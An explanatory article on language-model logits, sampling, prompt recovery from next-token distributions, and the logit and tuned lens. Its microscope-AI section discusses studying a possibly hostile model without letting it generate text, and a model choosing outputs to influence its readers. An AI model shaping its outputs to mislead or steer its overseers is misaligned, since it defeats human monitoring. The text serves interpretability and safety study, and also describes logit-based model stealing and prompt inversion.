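# Next-token logits and the logit lens as hidden outputs of a language model

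## What a forward pass produces and what sampling adds

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. Its output is a list of numbers. A second, much simpler program turns this output into prose by picking an item from the list, adding it to the text and running the model again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude combine the two programs, so their users never see the numbers. Researchers with access to the model can see them, along with all its intermediate computations.

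Some proposals for studying a powerful and possibly dangerous model rely on the separation between the forward pass and sampling. Researchers would run the model and inspect the numbers it computes, but never sample text from it. A model that writes nothing has no obvious way to mislead the people who study it. How much this restriction helps depends on how much of what the model would have written is already in those numbers, and on what counts as writing.

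### From text to a next-token distribution

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of such networks, calls it the dominant design behind today's assistants. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI described in 2019, is much smaller than current models but has the same basic parts. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 48 layers, a width of 1,600 numbers, and room for 1,024 tokens of input (Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*).

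A *token* is a word or a piece of a word from the model's vocabulary. In *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, Phuong and Hutter (2022) use the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." to explain why developers settled on pieces. Splitting the sentence into characters gives 36 symbols, and whole documents become very long. If it is split into words there are only 7, but the vocabulary must then be enormous and still has no entry for a new word. Developers instead give each common word its own token and break rare words into several. The vocabulary also includes single characters, so the tokens can spell out anything.

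The model first replaces each token with a vector, here a list of 1,600 numbers, from a table that it learned in training, and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. The result then passes through the 48 layers. Each layer keeps the old vector and adds to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the *hidden state*, the model's vector at one position after layer $\ell$. The term $a_\ell$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and $m_\ell$ comes from a small network that works on each position separately. Because each layer only adds to the hidden state, the last hidden state is the starting vector plus the contributions of all 48 layers. The sequence of hidden states from the first layer to the last is the *residual stream*.

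After its last layer, the model has a hidden state of 1,600 numbers for each position, which mean nothing to a human reader. The *unembedding matrix* turns them into scores for tokens. It has one row of 1,600 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, or about 80 million entries in all. To score a token, the model rescales the last hidden state, multiplies it entry by entry with that token's row, and adds up the products. The sum is the token's *logit*. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist explains in *interpreting GPT* (2020) that GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into scores at the end. Applying the matrix to the hidden states in between is called the logit lens.

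Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The *softmax* function converts them into probabilities, which together form the *next-token distribution*. For a token $i$ with logit $z_i$,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the input is "My grandma makes the best apple" and the vocabulary holds just three tokens, with made-up logits of 3, 1 and 0:

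| Token | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| pie | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |
| cake | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| juice | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |

The middle column adds up to 23.80, and each token's probability is its share of that total. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 103, 101 and 100 would give the same result. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is always about 7.4 times as likely. No probability is ever exactly zero, so the real model spreads some probability over all 50,257 tokens, even though most of them would make no sense after "apple".

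### One pass over a given text

A *forward pass* runs an input through all the model's layers once, turning tokens into next-token scores. In a model of the GPT type, an input of $T$ tokens gives $T$ next-token distributions, one for each position and not just the last. If every word of "My grandma makes the best apple" is one token, a single pass gives six distributions, the first for what follows "My", the second for what follows "My grandma", and so on. An input that fills GPT-2 XL's whole window gives 1,024 distributions, or about 51 million probabilities. The attention mask stops each position from using later ones, so the distribution after "My grandma" would be the same if the sentence had continued differently.

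All of these distributions depend on the text the researcher supplied, not on words the model generated. Suppose the distribution after "My grandma makes the best" ranks "soup" highest. The next position still holds "apple", because the researcher typed it, and the last distribution still covers what follows "apple". The prediction of "soup" may leave some trace at later positions, since attention can draw on the hidden states at earlier ones. But the pass never selects one token and discards the other 50,256.

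The same distributions also give the probability of the whole text. At each position one looks up the token that really does come next, and then one multiplies the results:

$$p(s_1,\dots,s_T) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

The probabilities from a forward pass are enough to get answers from a model that generates no text. Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on the Children's Book Test, which removes one word from a sentence in a story and offers ten candidates to fill the gap. For each candidate, they computed the probability of that word and the rest of the sentence, then chose the candidate with the highest probability. GPT-2 got 93.3% of the missing common nouns right and 89.1% of the missing names. The test supplied the ten candidates, though, so the probabilities were only used to choose among options that people had written.

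### The sampling loop

*Sampling* is how a distribution becomes prose. In the pseudocode of Phuong and Hutter it takes only a few lines:

1. Run the model on the text so far.
2. Take the distribution at the last position and ignore the others.
3. Draw one token at random, with the odds that the distribution gives.
4. Add the token to the end of the text and go back to step 1.

The sampling loop runs a forward pass, draws a token at random from the resulting distribution, and feeds that token back to the model as input. The layers, unembedding matrix and softmax are the same as in a single forward pass.

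The draw matters relatively little. It uses a random number generator outside the model, and anyone who has the distribution can make the draw. A setting called temperature, $\tau$, controls how random the draw is. The program raises every probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $\tau = 1$ the distribution is unchanged. At $\tau = 0.5$ the probability of "pie" in the example rises from 84% to 98%. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches one and the draw stops being random, yet the model still produces text. If anything, the draw destroys information, since it reduces 50,257 probabilities to one token.

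Sampling matters mainly because the sampled word becomes part of the next input. If the draw gives "cake", the next pass runs over "My grandma makes the best apple cake", an input that no researcher wrote, and everything after it has to fit a cake. After a hundred rounds, the last hundred tokens of the text have all come from the model's own earlier distributions. Models that write out a *chain of thought*, intermediate reasoning written as tokens before the answer, depend on this because later passes can use the partial results they have put into the text.

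A single forward pass cannot replace the sampling loop because it gives a complete distribution for only the first new token. Getting the distribution for the second would take a separate pass for each of the 50,257 possible first tokens, and the third would take about 2.5 billion passes. Sampling avoids this by following only one sequence of tokens.

A model can repeat some of its layers within one forward pass. This adds computation but is not a sampling loop, because no token is produced and fed back in between the repetitions. Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists an example, GLM-5.4, a model from November 2026 that sends its data through 28 of its 78 layers twice.

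A researcher who reads the top token off a screen and types it at the end of the input has carried out one round of sampling by hand, at zero temperature. A rule against generating text still allows this unless it also covers the inputs. A *fixed input* is a text that researchers choose before they see any reading of the model. An *adaptive input* is chosen in light of earlier readings, so the model's predictions can influence its later inputs even when a person enters them.

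### Microscope AI

The idea of getting knowledge from a model without using its outputs goes back to Chris Olah, who in 2019 led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) explained why Olah thought such work could make advanced AI safer, cautioning that the post gives his own interpretation and not necessarily Olah's beliefs. He listed four reasons in order of importance, the last being *microscope AI*. Developers could train a model purely to predict data, use interpretability tools to work out what it has learned, and leave the acting to people or a separate process, though they tend to assume that they must build agents, systems that take actions in the world.

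Olah illustrates this with Google Translate, which normally takes in a sentence and returns a translation. The microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the program, and its user might never ask for a translation.

A year later, Hubinger (2020) reduced the proposal to two steps in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. First, developers train a predictive model on the data they want to understand, and use transparency tools to verify that the model is not performing any optimisation (roughly, searching for whatever best serves some goal). Second, they use the tools to find out what the model learned about the data, and that knowledge guides human decisions.

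The verification in the first step is less reliable than it sounds. A good model of the world should be able to answer questions about which action would be best for someone in a given situation, and it seems quite likely to need some kind of optimisation to do so. Hubinger therefore leaves open whether one can sensibly separate modelling from optimising, let alone detect the difference with real tools.

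It is also unclear whether anyone would use microscopes. Olah himself thought they were unlikely to compete with agents, and put more weight on other uses of interpretability, such as auditing a model before release. Hubinger thought they would not be used for fine motor control, or for large numbers of small decisions where a human in the loop is too expensive. For a few big decisions, such as those of a chief executive, better human understanding might be enough.

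Microscope AI remains an open problem for interpretability researchers, partly because their tools are limited. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for tracing a computation through a network explain how it arrived at one specific token, and behaviour that unfolds over many generated tokens is still hard to explain. These methods suit a regime of single forward passes, but much of what researchers can learn from them today is about which token comes next.

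This makes looking inside a model harder to separate from reading its output than the Google Translate example suggests. Logits are strictly outputs, though few people would call a table of scores a conversation. Hidden states are internal, but Barez and colleagues include token distributions and natural-language descriptions among the forms in which interpretability findings reach people. A researcher may therefore read words that came from a model without ever having it write a sentence.

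### Three senses of speaking

Whether such a researcher has let the model speak depends partly on what "speak" means. It helps to distinguish three senses of the word, though this is a working division for this question and not standard vocabulary in the field.

*Speech as content* means that information in the model reaches a reader in readable form. For example, a nurse who reads 39.5 degrees off a thermometer learns that the patient has a fever, even if the patient is asleep and nobody has composed a message.

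*Speech as composition* means that the model builds a message step by step, with its earlier words shaping its later ones. Someone who works out a restaurant bill aloud does the same, whether or not anyone is listening. They state the subtotal, use it to calculate the tip, and then use both to work out each person's share.

*Speech as address* means that what the model conveys is chosen for its effect on the reader. For example, a driver flashes the headlights to get another car to go first, but composes nothing and conveys very little information. For a model that might be hostile, this is the most worrying of the three. Choosing words for their effect is a form of optimisation, and in Hubinger's version of microscope AI, the developers use their tools to check that the model isn't optimising.

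## How much information the final logits carry

Sampling reduces the next-token distribution to one token, so a researcher who records the distribution gets more information from the same forward pass. Information theory sets an upper limit on this extra information, and experiments with trained decoders show how much of it people can recover so far.

### Bits in a token and bits in the logits

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one item out of $N$ equally likely ones takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so a token from GPT-2 XL's vocabulary carries at most

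$$\log_2 50{,}257 \approx 15.6 \text{ bits}$$

Most tokens carry far less, because readers can partly predict them. Someone who has read "My grandma makes the best apple" expects "pie". If the chances are 84% for "pie", 11% for "cake" and 4% for "juice", as in the earlier example, learning which one comes next gives about 0.76 bits of information on average.

The logits look vastly richer. There are 50,257 of them, and at 16 bits each the list takes up 804,112 bits. But the logits do not vary independently, because the unembedding matrix stays the same for every input. Anyone who has it can work out the whole list from the 1,600 numbers of the last hidden state. At 16 bits a number, the logits therefore carry at most

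$$1{,}600 \times 16 = 25{,}600 \text{ bits}$$

This is only 3% of the first count, but it is as much information as about 1,640 tokens can carry at their maximum of 15.6 bits each. The gap is wider in newer models. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and a width of 2,880. By the same arithmetic, one of its tokens carries at most 17.6 bits and its logits carry at most 46,080 bits, about 2,600 times as much.

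The logits from a single pass cannot use all of this capacity to carry information about the input. A trained model gives the same logits whenever it runs on the same text, so the logits cannot distinguish more cases than there are possible inputs. GPT-2 XL's full window of 1,024 tokens holds at most about 16,000 bits, and a six-token input holds at most 94. A researcher who typed the input already knows those bits, but can still learn from the logits how the model processed the text, which depends on what training stored in its weights.

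### The softmax bottleneck

Researchers call the limit that a model's width places on its output the *softmax bottleneck*. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) derived it in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* by imagining a table with a row for every possible context and a column for every token, where each entry is the logarithm of the true probability that the token follows the context. A language model approximates this table by multiplying two matrices, one with $d$ numbers for each context (the hidden states) and one with $d$ numbers for each token (the unembedding matrix).

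The *rank* of a table is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a sum of multiples of the others. A product of two such matrices has a rank of at most $d$. Adding a constant to every entry in a row doesn't change the softmax output, and doing this to any number of rows changes the rank by at most one. So if the true table has a rank above $d + 1$, the model must get the distribution wrong for at least one context, however good its layers are.

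Yang and colleagues suspected that the true table has a very high rank, because small differences in context change what comes next. The word "north" is often followed by "korea" in an article on international politics, but rarely in a textbook on American domestic history. Nobody has the true table, so their evidence was indirect. Models that averaged several softmax distributions, and so were not subject to the rank limit, predicted text better.

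Outsiders can measure the bottleneck from the logits. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) ran models on random prompts and counted how many independent directions the logit vectors spanned. The count rises with each new prompt until it reaches the model's width, then levels off. For GPT-2 XL, whose width is 1,600, they got 1,599, give or take one. They also used OpenAI's public interface to find that two of its commercial models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. The number of quantities that can vary freely is slightly lower than the width because, as *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains, the rescaling before the unembedding matrix puts the hidden states on a sphere, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid.

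One can also run the calculation backwards, from probabilities to the hidden state. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, use the fact that the softmax denominator cancels when one compares two tokens:

$$\log p_i - \log p_r = (w_i - w_r) \cdot h$$

Here $h$ is the rescaled last hidden state, $w_i$ is the unembedding row for token $i$, and $r$ is any reference token. Comparing the probabilities of tokens $i$ and $r$ gives one linear equation in the 1,600 unknown entries of $h$. For GPT-2 XL, 1,601 well-chosen probabilities are therefore enough to find $h$, and from it the other 48,656 probabilities. In practice, Nazir and colleagues used about 100 extra tokens because some rows of the unembedding matrix are nearly redundant.

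The full next-token distribution thus carries the same information as the last hidden state. At this point in the network, researchers can learn the same things whether a rule lets them inspect only the model's internals or only its outputs.

The softmax bottleneck barely restricts the most likely tokens. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove that even a random unembedding matrix can produce accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) includes a proof that a width of two is enough to give the top token any desired probability. The bottleneck mainly restricts the long tail of unlikely tokens, whose probabilities cannot all vary independently.

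Tokens with low probability almost never appear in sampled text, but their logits hold information. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym. They compared the next-token distributions before and after, at varying distances from the change. As the distance grows, a measure that gives most weight to likely tokens can fall to zero, but the stored 16-bit numbers still differ. The logits therefore carry information about the changed word even where sampled text would almost never reveal it.

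### What the logits reveal about an image

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple (2026) tested whether specific facts that nobody asked the model about can be read from its logits. They used three models that take both images and text: Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B. They showed each model a picture, asked whether it contained a certain object, and told the model to give a one-word reply, which carries at most one bit.

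Many of the pictures came from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders. Every object has one of eight colours, is large or small, and is made of metal or rubber. The questions used the shortest description that singled out an object, such as "gray rubber cube", so they always mentioned its shape but often left out other properties. Half the questions were about objects that were not in the picture. The researchers also used MSCOCO, a collection of ordinary photographs, and added blur or noise to pictures from both sets.

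For each question, they recorded three kinds of numbers from the forward pass that produced the reply:

- the hidden states at every layer
- the final logits of the top $k$ tokens, for various values of $k$
- the *trajectories* of the yes and no logits across the layers, which they got with the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a learned correction for each layer

They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property of the picture from such numbers. Most of the probes were linear, meaning they only compute weighted sums. The researchers tested the probes on pictures not used to train them.

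The table shows linear probe results for LLaVA-7B. $L$ is the number of layers, between 33 and 41 depending on the model, so $2L$ is roughly 70 to 80 logits. The first four columns are about the object in the question. The last two are about how many other objects are in a CLEVR scene and whether there is a person in a photograph, neither of which the question mentioned.

| What the probe sees | Colour | Shape | Material | Size | Other objects (average error) | Person in photograph |
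|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 12% | 33% | 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 50% |
| Best hidden state | 81% | 100% | 80% | 85% | 0.66 | 94% |
| Yes and no trajectories | 68% | 99% | 63% | 76% | 1.19 | 71% |
| Yes and no logits | 14% | 34% | 52% | 55% | 1.78 | 50% |
| Top $2L$ logits | 79% | 96% | 71% | 77% | 1.17 | 84% |
| Top $2L$, only 20 visible | 54% | 71% | 60% | 71% | 1.54 | 53% |

The yes and no logits reveal very little beyond the answer. With 70 or 80 logits, a probe can identify the object's colour almost as well as it can from the best hidden state. Colour accuracy is also close to that of the hidden states in the other two models, at 85% for Qwen and 75% for Llama. With about 15 times as many logits as layers, the average error in predicting the number of other objects falls to between 0.84 and 0.88.

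Some of this information might come from the question rather than the picture. A model asked about a blue cylinder has the word "blue" in its input, and a probe could pick up the color from that. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore compared properties that the question mentioned with properties that it left out. Probes identified the mentioned properties more accurately, but they did better than chance on both kinds, even when they used only the ten or so logits for variants of "yes" and "no". When they used half as many logits as the model has layers, accuracy was high for both.

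This test used dozens of logits, which is more than many users can get. The researchers chose the tokens whose logits were highest anywhere in the training data, so the probe always received logits for the same tokens. Many commercial services show only the 20 highest logits for each query, and the tokens in that list vary from one query to the next. To imitate such a service, the researchers replaced all the other logits with the lowest visible value. For LLaVA, the accuracy for colour fell from 79% to 54%, still far above chance, while the accuracy for people in photographs fell to 53%. Including more tokens in the probe's input raised the accuracy for people only to 62%. A top-20 list therefore carries some information about the object in question and very little about the rest of a photograph.

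With linear probes, the final logits do about as well as the trajectories or better in every column, even though the trajectories require access to every layer. The yes and no trajectories contain two numbers per layer, so they are exactly as long as the list of $2L$ logits. The result depends partly on the probe. When the researchers used a small neural network that takes the order of the layers into account, the trajectories revealed a person in the photograph 93% of the time, against 84% for a linear probe on the logits. Overall, they concluded that the trajectories leak more than the logits about the background and roughly as much about the object in question.

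The four properties can combine in 96 ways, so reading all four perfectly would give 6.6 bits. That is several times what the one-word reply can convey, but a tiny fraction of what the logits could carry.

### Recovering the prompt

Other researchers have tried to recover a model's entire input from its next-token distribution. Morris and colleagues started this line of work with Llama 2, an open model from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They ran it on 2.33 million prompts and recorded the distribution for the first token after each. Then they trained T5, a small language model from Google, to reconstruct each prompt from its distribution. T5 normally takes text as input, so they cut each list of 32,000 log-probabilities into 42 pieces and fed them in as if they were the words of a sentence.

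T5 exactly reconstructed 27% of the prompts it had not seen in training, including "What are the benefits of practicing mindfulness meditation?" For others, it recovered the general topic but not the details. For example, it reconstructed a request for an essay on emotions in decision-making as a request for an essay on empathy. The method needs nearly the whole distribution, and reconstructions were poor when the researchers kept only the most likely tokens. A top-20 list is not enough to rebuild a prompt this way, though it may be enough to guess an object's colour.

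Morris and colleagues also trained T5 on text sampled from the chat version of Llama 2. It recovered none of the prompts exactly, compared with 23% from the distributions. That result understates how much text reveals, because a later method, output-to-prompt, recovered 21% of the chat model's prompts from text alone when Nazir and colleagues tested it. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method uses about 64 sampled answers for each prompt. For the chat model, then, one distribution recovered slightly more prompts than dozens of complete answers did. For the original Llama 2, which has no chat training, text did better, recovering 41% of prompts against 27% from the distribution. Models without chat training often repeat their prompt verbatim, so it can be read directly in the output.

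Nazir and colleagues' own method uses the compression described above. It reduces each distribution to about as many numbers as the model is wide, which makes it practical to give the decoder many distributions at once. This table shows how many prompts it recovered exactly from Llama 2 Chat:

| Type of prompt | One distribution | 64 generated steps |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions like those in the decoder's training | 24.3% | 51.1% |
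| Programming tasks | 3.2% | 60.5% |
| Conversations about helpfulness and harm | 1.5% | 13.0% |

Only the middle column describes a single forward pass. In the last column, the model's top token went back into the input after every step, so the model was generating text at zero temperature. The generated text repeats or paraphrases parts of the prompt that barely show in the first distribution. In one example, the decoder could recover the word "afraid" only after the model had produced "fear". Without feeding tokens back in, exact recovery for programming tasks would have fallen from 60.5% to 3.2%.

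The decoder recovered only 3% of the programming prompts exactly in a single pass, but it got many of the words right in the rest. On average, its guesses scored 68% on a measure of how many tokens they shared with the true prompt.

### Whether the decoder does the talking

It is fair to ask whether the words in these experiments come from the model at all, because the model outputs a distribution over 32,000 tokens and someone had to train a second program to turn that into a sentence. GPT-4 recovered none of the prompts when Morris and colleagues showed it the most likely tokens and some worked examples.

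T5 contributes material of its own. One prompt asked whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year that *Of Mice and Men* came out. T5 returned a similar question about J. D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. It gave the correct publication year for Salinger's book, which must have come from its own training. T5 took the form of the question from the distribution but filled in the names itself, since the raw probabilities did not favour either title.

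The Apple probes are less able to invent information, since a linear probe has no knowledge of the world and can only output the labels it was trained on. With LLaVA, the same type of probe identifies colours 14% of the time from two logits and 79% of the time from the longer list. The training labels are the same in both cases, so the improvement must come from the logits. However, each probe detects only the attribute its trainers chose, such as colour.

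One can also recover the prompt without a trained decoder. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that if a standard transformer's training starts from random weights, the probability that two different prompts lead to the same last hidden state is zero. The proof can fail for models that round their numbers heavily, but the researchers made billions of comparisons on six models and found no such collisions.

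They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt without any learning. It runs the model on candidate tokens for the first position, keeps the one whose hidden state matches the recorded one, and repeats this for each later position. The procedure uses no information about language except what is in the model. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes a faster search of this general kind, which recovered 97.5% of 200 web texts exactly.

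Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm needs the hidden states at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. The logits after a prompt reflect only that last state. But the full logits determine it, so anyone who has the weights can check a guessed prompt by running the model on it and comparing the logits. Finding the right guess is hard, because GPT-2 XL has about 2.5 billion possible prompts of just two tokens. The logits already contain the information that distinguishes one prompt from another, so a trained decoder mainly shortens the search by supplying plausible guesses, though it sometimes gets names wrong.

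### Information that the model does not use

Fedzechkina and colleagues note that probes measure whether information is available in a model, not whether it affects the answer. In their experiment, most of the information apparently had no effect. The unmentioned properties showed up in the wider set of logits but did not, in practice, change the probability of "yes" or "no". Image noise did change it. As the researchers added more of one type of noise to photographs, LLaVA's average probability of "yes" for objects that were present fell from 84% to 3%.

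Hidden states show a similar separation. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) compares the directions in a language model's middle layers where a small change most affects the next-token distribution with the directions where hidden states differ between prompts. On a scale where 1 means the two sets of directions coincide, five models scored between 0.33 and 0.77. Much of what identifies a prompt therefore lies in directions that matter relatively little for the prediction.

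One would expect such leftovers from the way transformers are built and trained. Each layer adds to the hidden state, and nothing routinely erases what is already there. Training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the actual next token, so it matters little whether an absurd continuation gets a probability of one in a million or two in a million. Morris and colleagues also found that prompts were about equally easy to recover from small and large versions of GPT-2. One would expect size to matter more if the traces were messages that a model composed with skill.

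The logits carry enough content to count as speech. Recovering a prompt from them is weak evidence for this on its own, because the researcher who chose the prompt already knows it. The Apple results are stronger evidence. The model had to infer from the pixels that a sphere was made of metal, and a reader can learn this from the logits of a reply that was only about whether the sphere was there. The reader needs a trained decoder first. The Apple probes did better than chance after 100 example queries and stopped improving much at around 5,000, while T5 needed two million prompts.

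A single distribution has no composition, because all of its probabilities come from the same hidden state at once and no word in it can build on another. These experiments also provide no evidence of speech as address. They recovered facts that the researchers had picked in advance, such as the colour of a sphere, from models that had no apparent reason to reveal or hide them. A test for address would have to give the model something to gain from the reader's reaction and then check whether the logits changed.

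## The logit lens and the tuned lens

GPT-2 XL computes 47 hidden states at each position before the last one, one after each layer, and all of them can be multiplied by the same unembedding matrix as the last one. A *lens* is a method that decodes one of these earlier hidden states into scores over the vocabulary. Applying a lens throughout a text produces a ranked list of tokens for every layer and every position, including many words that the model never outputs.

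### Skipping the remaining layers

The last hidden state is the one after layer $\ell$ plus the attention terms $a$ and network terms $m$ of all later layers, so the final logits are

$$z = W_U\,\text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)\Big)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, $L$ is the number of layers, and norm is the rescaling before the matrix. The logit lens sets the sum to zero:

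$$z_\ell = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

These are the scores that the model would give if every layer after $\ell$ added nothing. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's real logits. At layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, it skips the remaining 24 layers. A single forward pass produces all the hidden states, so researchers can apply the lens throughout a text without sampling a token.

The formula does not guarantee that the top tokens will make sense. *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist's post introducing the logit lens, describes a hypothetical model that does the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors at every layer. The vectors would keep all their information, but the lens would output gibberish. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why GPT-2 does not work like that. Its layers only add to the hidden state, so leaving the vector unchanged is the easiest thing for a layer to learn. Training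 also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

### Guesses that GPT-2 drops

nostalgebraist tried the lens on the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. After the words "model with 175", the top token at some middle layers was "million". Later layers moved to a comma, which became the model's final prediction. The abstract itself continues with "billion". "Million" therefore appears neither in the text nor in the model's top prediction, and someone who sampled at zero temperature would have seen only the comma.

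Other early guesses were also wrong but plausible. After "GPT-3, an", middle layers predicted "enormous" or "massive". After "an aut", they predicted "oreceptor" (making "autoreceptor"), while later layers predicted "oregressive" (making "autoregressive"). The first few layers often gave nonsense such as "Garland", the next ones gave words of the right type, and the rest refined the guess. By the middle of the network, the model's final top token was usually already near the top of the ranking.

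The lens can also miss a word that the model must already represent. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a sentence containing the phrase "when people say plasma", then a second sentence that repeated the phrase but stopped just before "plasma". GPT-2 predicted the word correctly, but the lens ranked it low until the very last layers. The model could only have copied the word from the first sentence, so earlier layers must have held some trace of it that the lens did not decode. nostalgebraist therefore presented the method as a partial view and expected the hidden states to hold other information that does not appear as token scores.

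### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens worked better on GPT-2 than on some other models. It gave poor results on GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and in 2021 nostalgebraist tried to fix this by dropping all the remaining layers except the last one, which helped only partly. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that even the improved version gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. With two other open models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often just the input token.

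The logit lens can fail partly because hidden states change format as they pass through the network. Belrose and colleagues measured which of the numbers in a hidden state tend to vary together at each layer of Pythia 12B, a model built for this kind of research. The further apart two layers were, the less their patterns matched. Layer 4 also introduced two dimensions whose variance was far larger than that of the rest. The unembedding matrix is trained to read the format of the last layer, where the pattern often changes sharply, so applying it to earlier layers can give misleading results.

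Setting the later layers' contributions to zero also removes their average, which is not zero and which the model may rely on as a constant. This shifts every reading in the same direction.

Belrose and colleagues measured this *bias* by averaging each token's probability over a large collection of text, once for the lens and once for the model's final output. An unbiased lens could be wrong about individual words but would get these averages right. They compared the two sets of averages with the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far a distribution $q$ is from a distribution $p$:

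$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. If the final output gives "pie", "cake" and "juice" probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, and a middle layer gives them 20%, 50% and 30%, the divergence is about 1.4 bits. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias of the logit lens was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A lens would have a bias of 4 bits if, for example, it gave a sixteenth of the correct probability to each token that the model uses, and the rest to tokens that the model never predicts. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure, though Pythia 12B is 75 times as large.

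Belrose and colleagues object to reading the sequence of lens outputs as a belief that the model revises layer by layer. They argue that a rational agent's beliefs do not move in a direction that others can predict in advance, but anyone who knew which tokens the lens undervalues could bet on them at every layer and win on average.

### The tuned lens

To correct both problems, Belrose and colleagues trained a small translator for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$. The translator changes the hidden state before the usual decoding:

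$$z_\ell^{\text{tuned}} = W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ approximates the average contribution of the missing layers. The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the hidden state from the format of layer $\ell$ into that of the last layer. A translator for a model as wide as GPT-2 XL has about 2.6 million parameters, whereas learning a new unembedding matrix for each layer would take 80 million per layer.

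The model itself stays frozen during this training. Each translator starts out changing nothing, which makes it identical to the logit lens, and the training then adjusts it to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,p_\ell^{\text{tuned}})\big]$$

where $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's own next-token distribution and the average runs over many texts. The target is what the model predicts, not what the text really says next. A translator therefore gets no reward for learning facts about language that the model lacks, a common worry with probes that researchers train on correct answers.

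The tuned lens greatly reduced the bias. It also had lower *perplexity*, a standard score for predictions that is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the predictor is choosing between. For the Pythia models and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, its perplexity was lower than the logit lens's at every layer and varied less between models. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had shown no meaningful predictions before layer 21, but the tuned lens gave sensible ones from much earlier layers.

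The translators also work on models they were not trained on. Vicuna 13B is a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B. On a set of assistant conversations, a lens trained on LLaMA worked about as well for Vicuna as one trained on Vicuna itself.

### Causal basis extraction

A lens might predict the model's output well by using features that the model ignores. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues developed *causal basis extraction*, which finds the directions in a hidden state that most influence the lens's predictions and then tests whether they also influence the model's output. A direction here is a unit vector $v$, and a hidden state has a component along it, just as a walker's position has a northward component.

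1. Collect the hidden states at one layer for a large batch of text, about 131,000 tokens.
2. Erase a direction $v$ by setting the amount of it in every hidden state to the average for the dataset.
3. Measure how much this changes the lens's output, using the average KL divergence between the distributions before and after. This is the direction's *influence*.
4. Search for the direction with the highest influence and keep it.
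5. Repeat the search among directions at right angles to all those already found.
6. Erase each direction in the model itself, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the final output changes.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean that both put the directions in the same order. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. The reverse was somewhat more common, since erasing each direction had at least a small effect on the model.

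They also tested whether altering the hidden state changes the lens's output and the model's final output in the same way. If an alteration makes the lens favour "dog", for example, the final output should favour "dog" too. They took the ten most influential directions, replaced their contents with those from an unrelated text, and compared how the two outputs changed. In Pythia 160M, the changes matched better at later layers, and better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

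These tests support the tuned lens as a whole, but they do not validate individual readings. A high correlation across many directions does not show that any later layer used "million" after "model with 175".

### How researchers use the lenses in 2026

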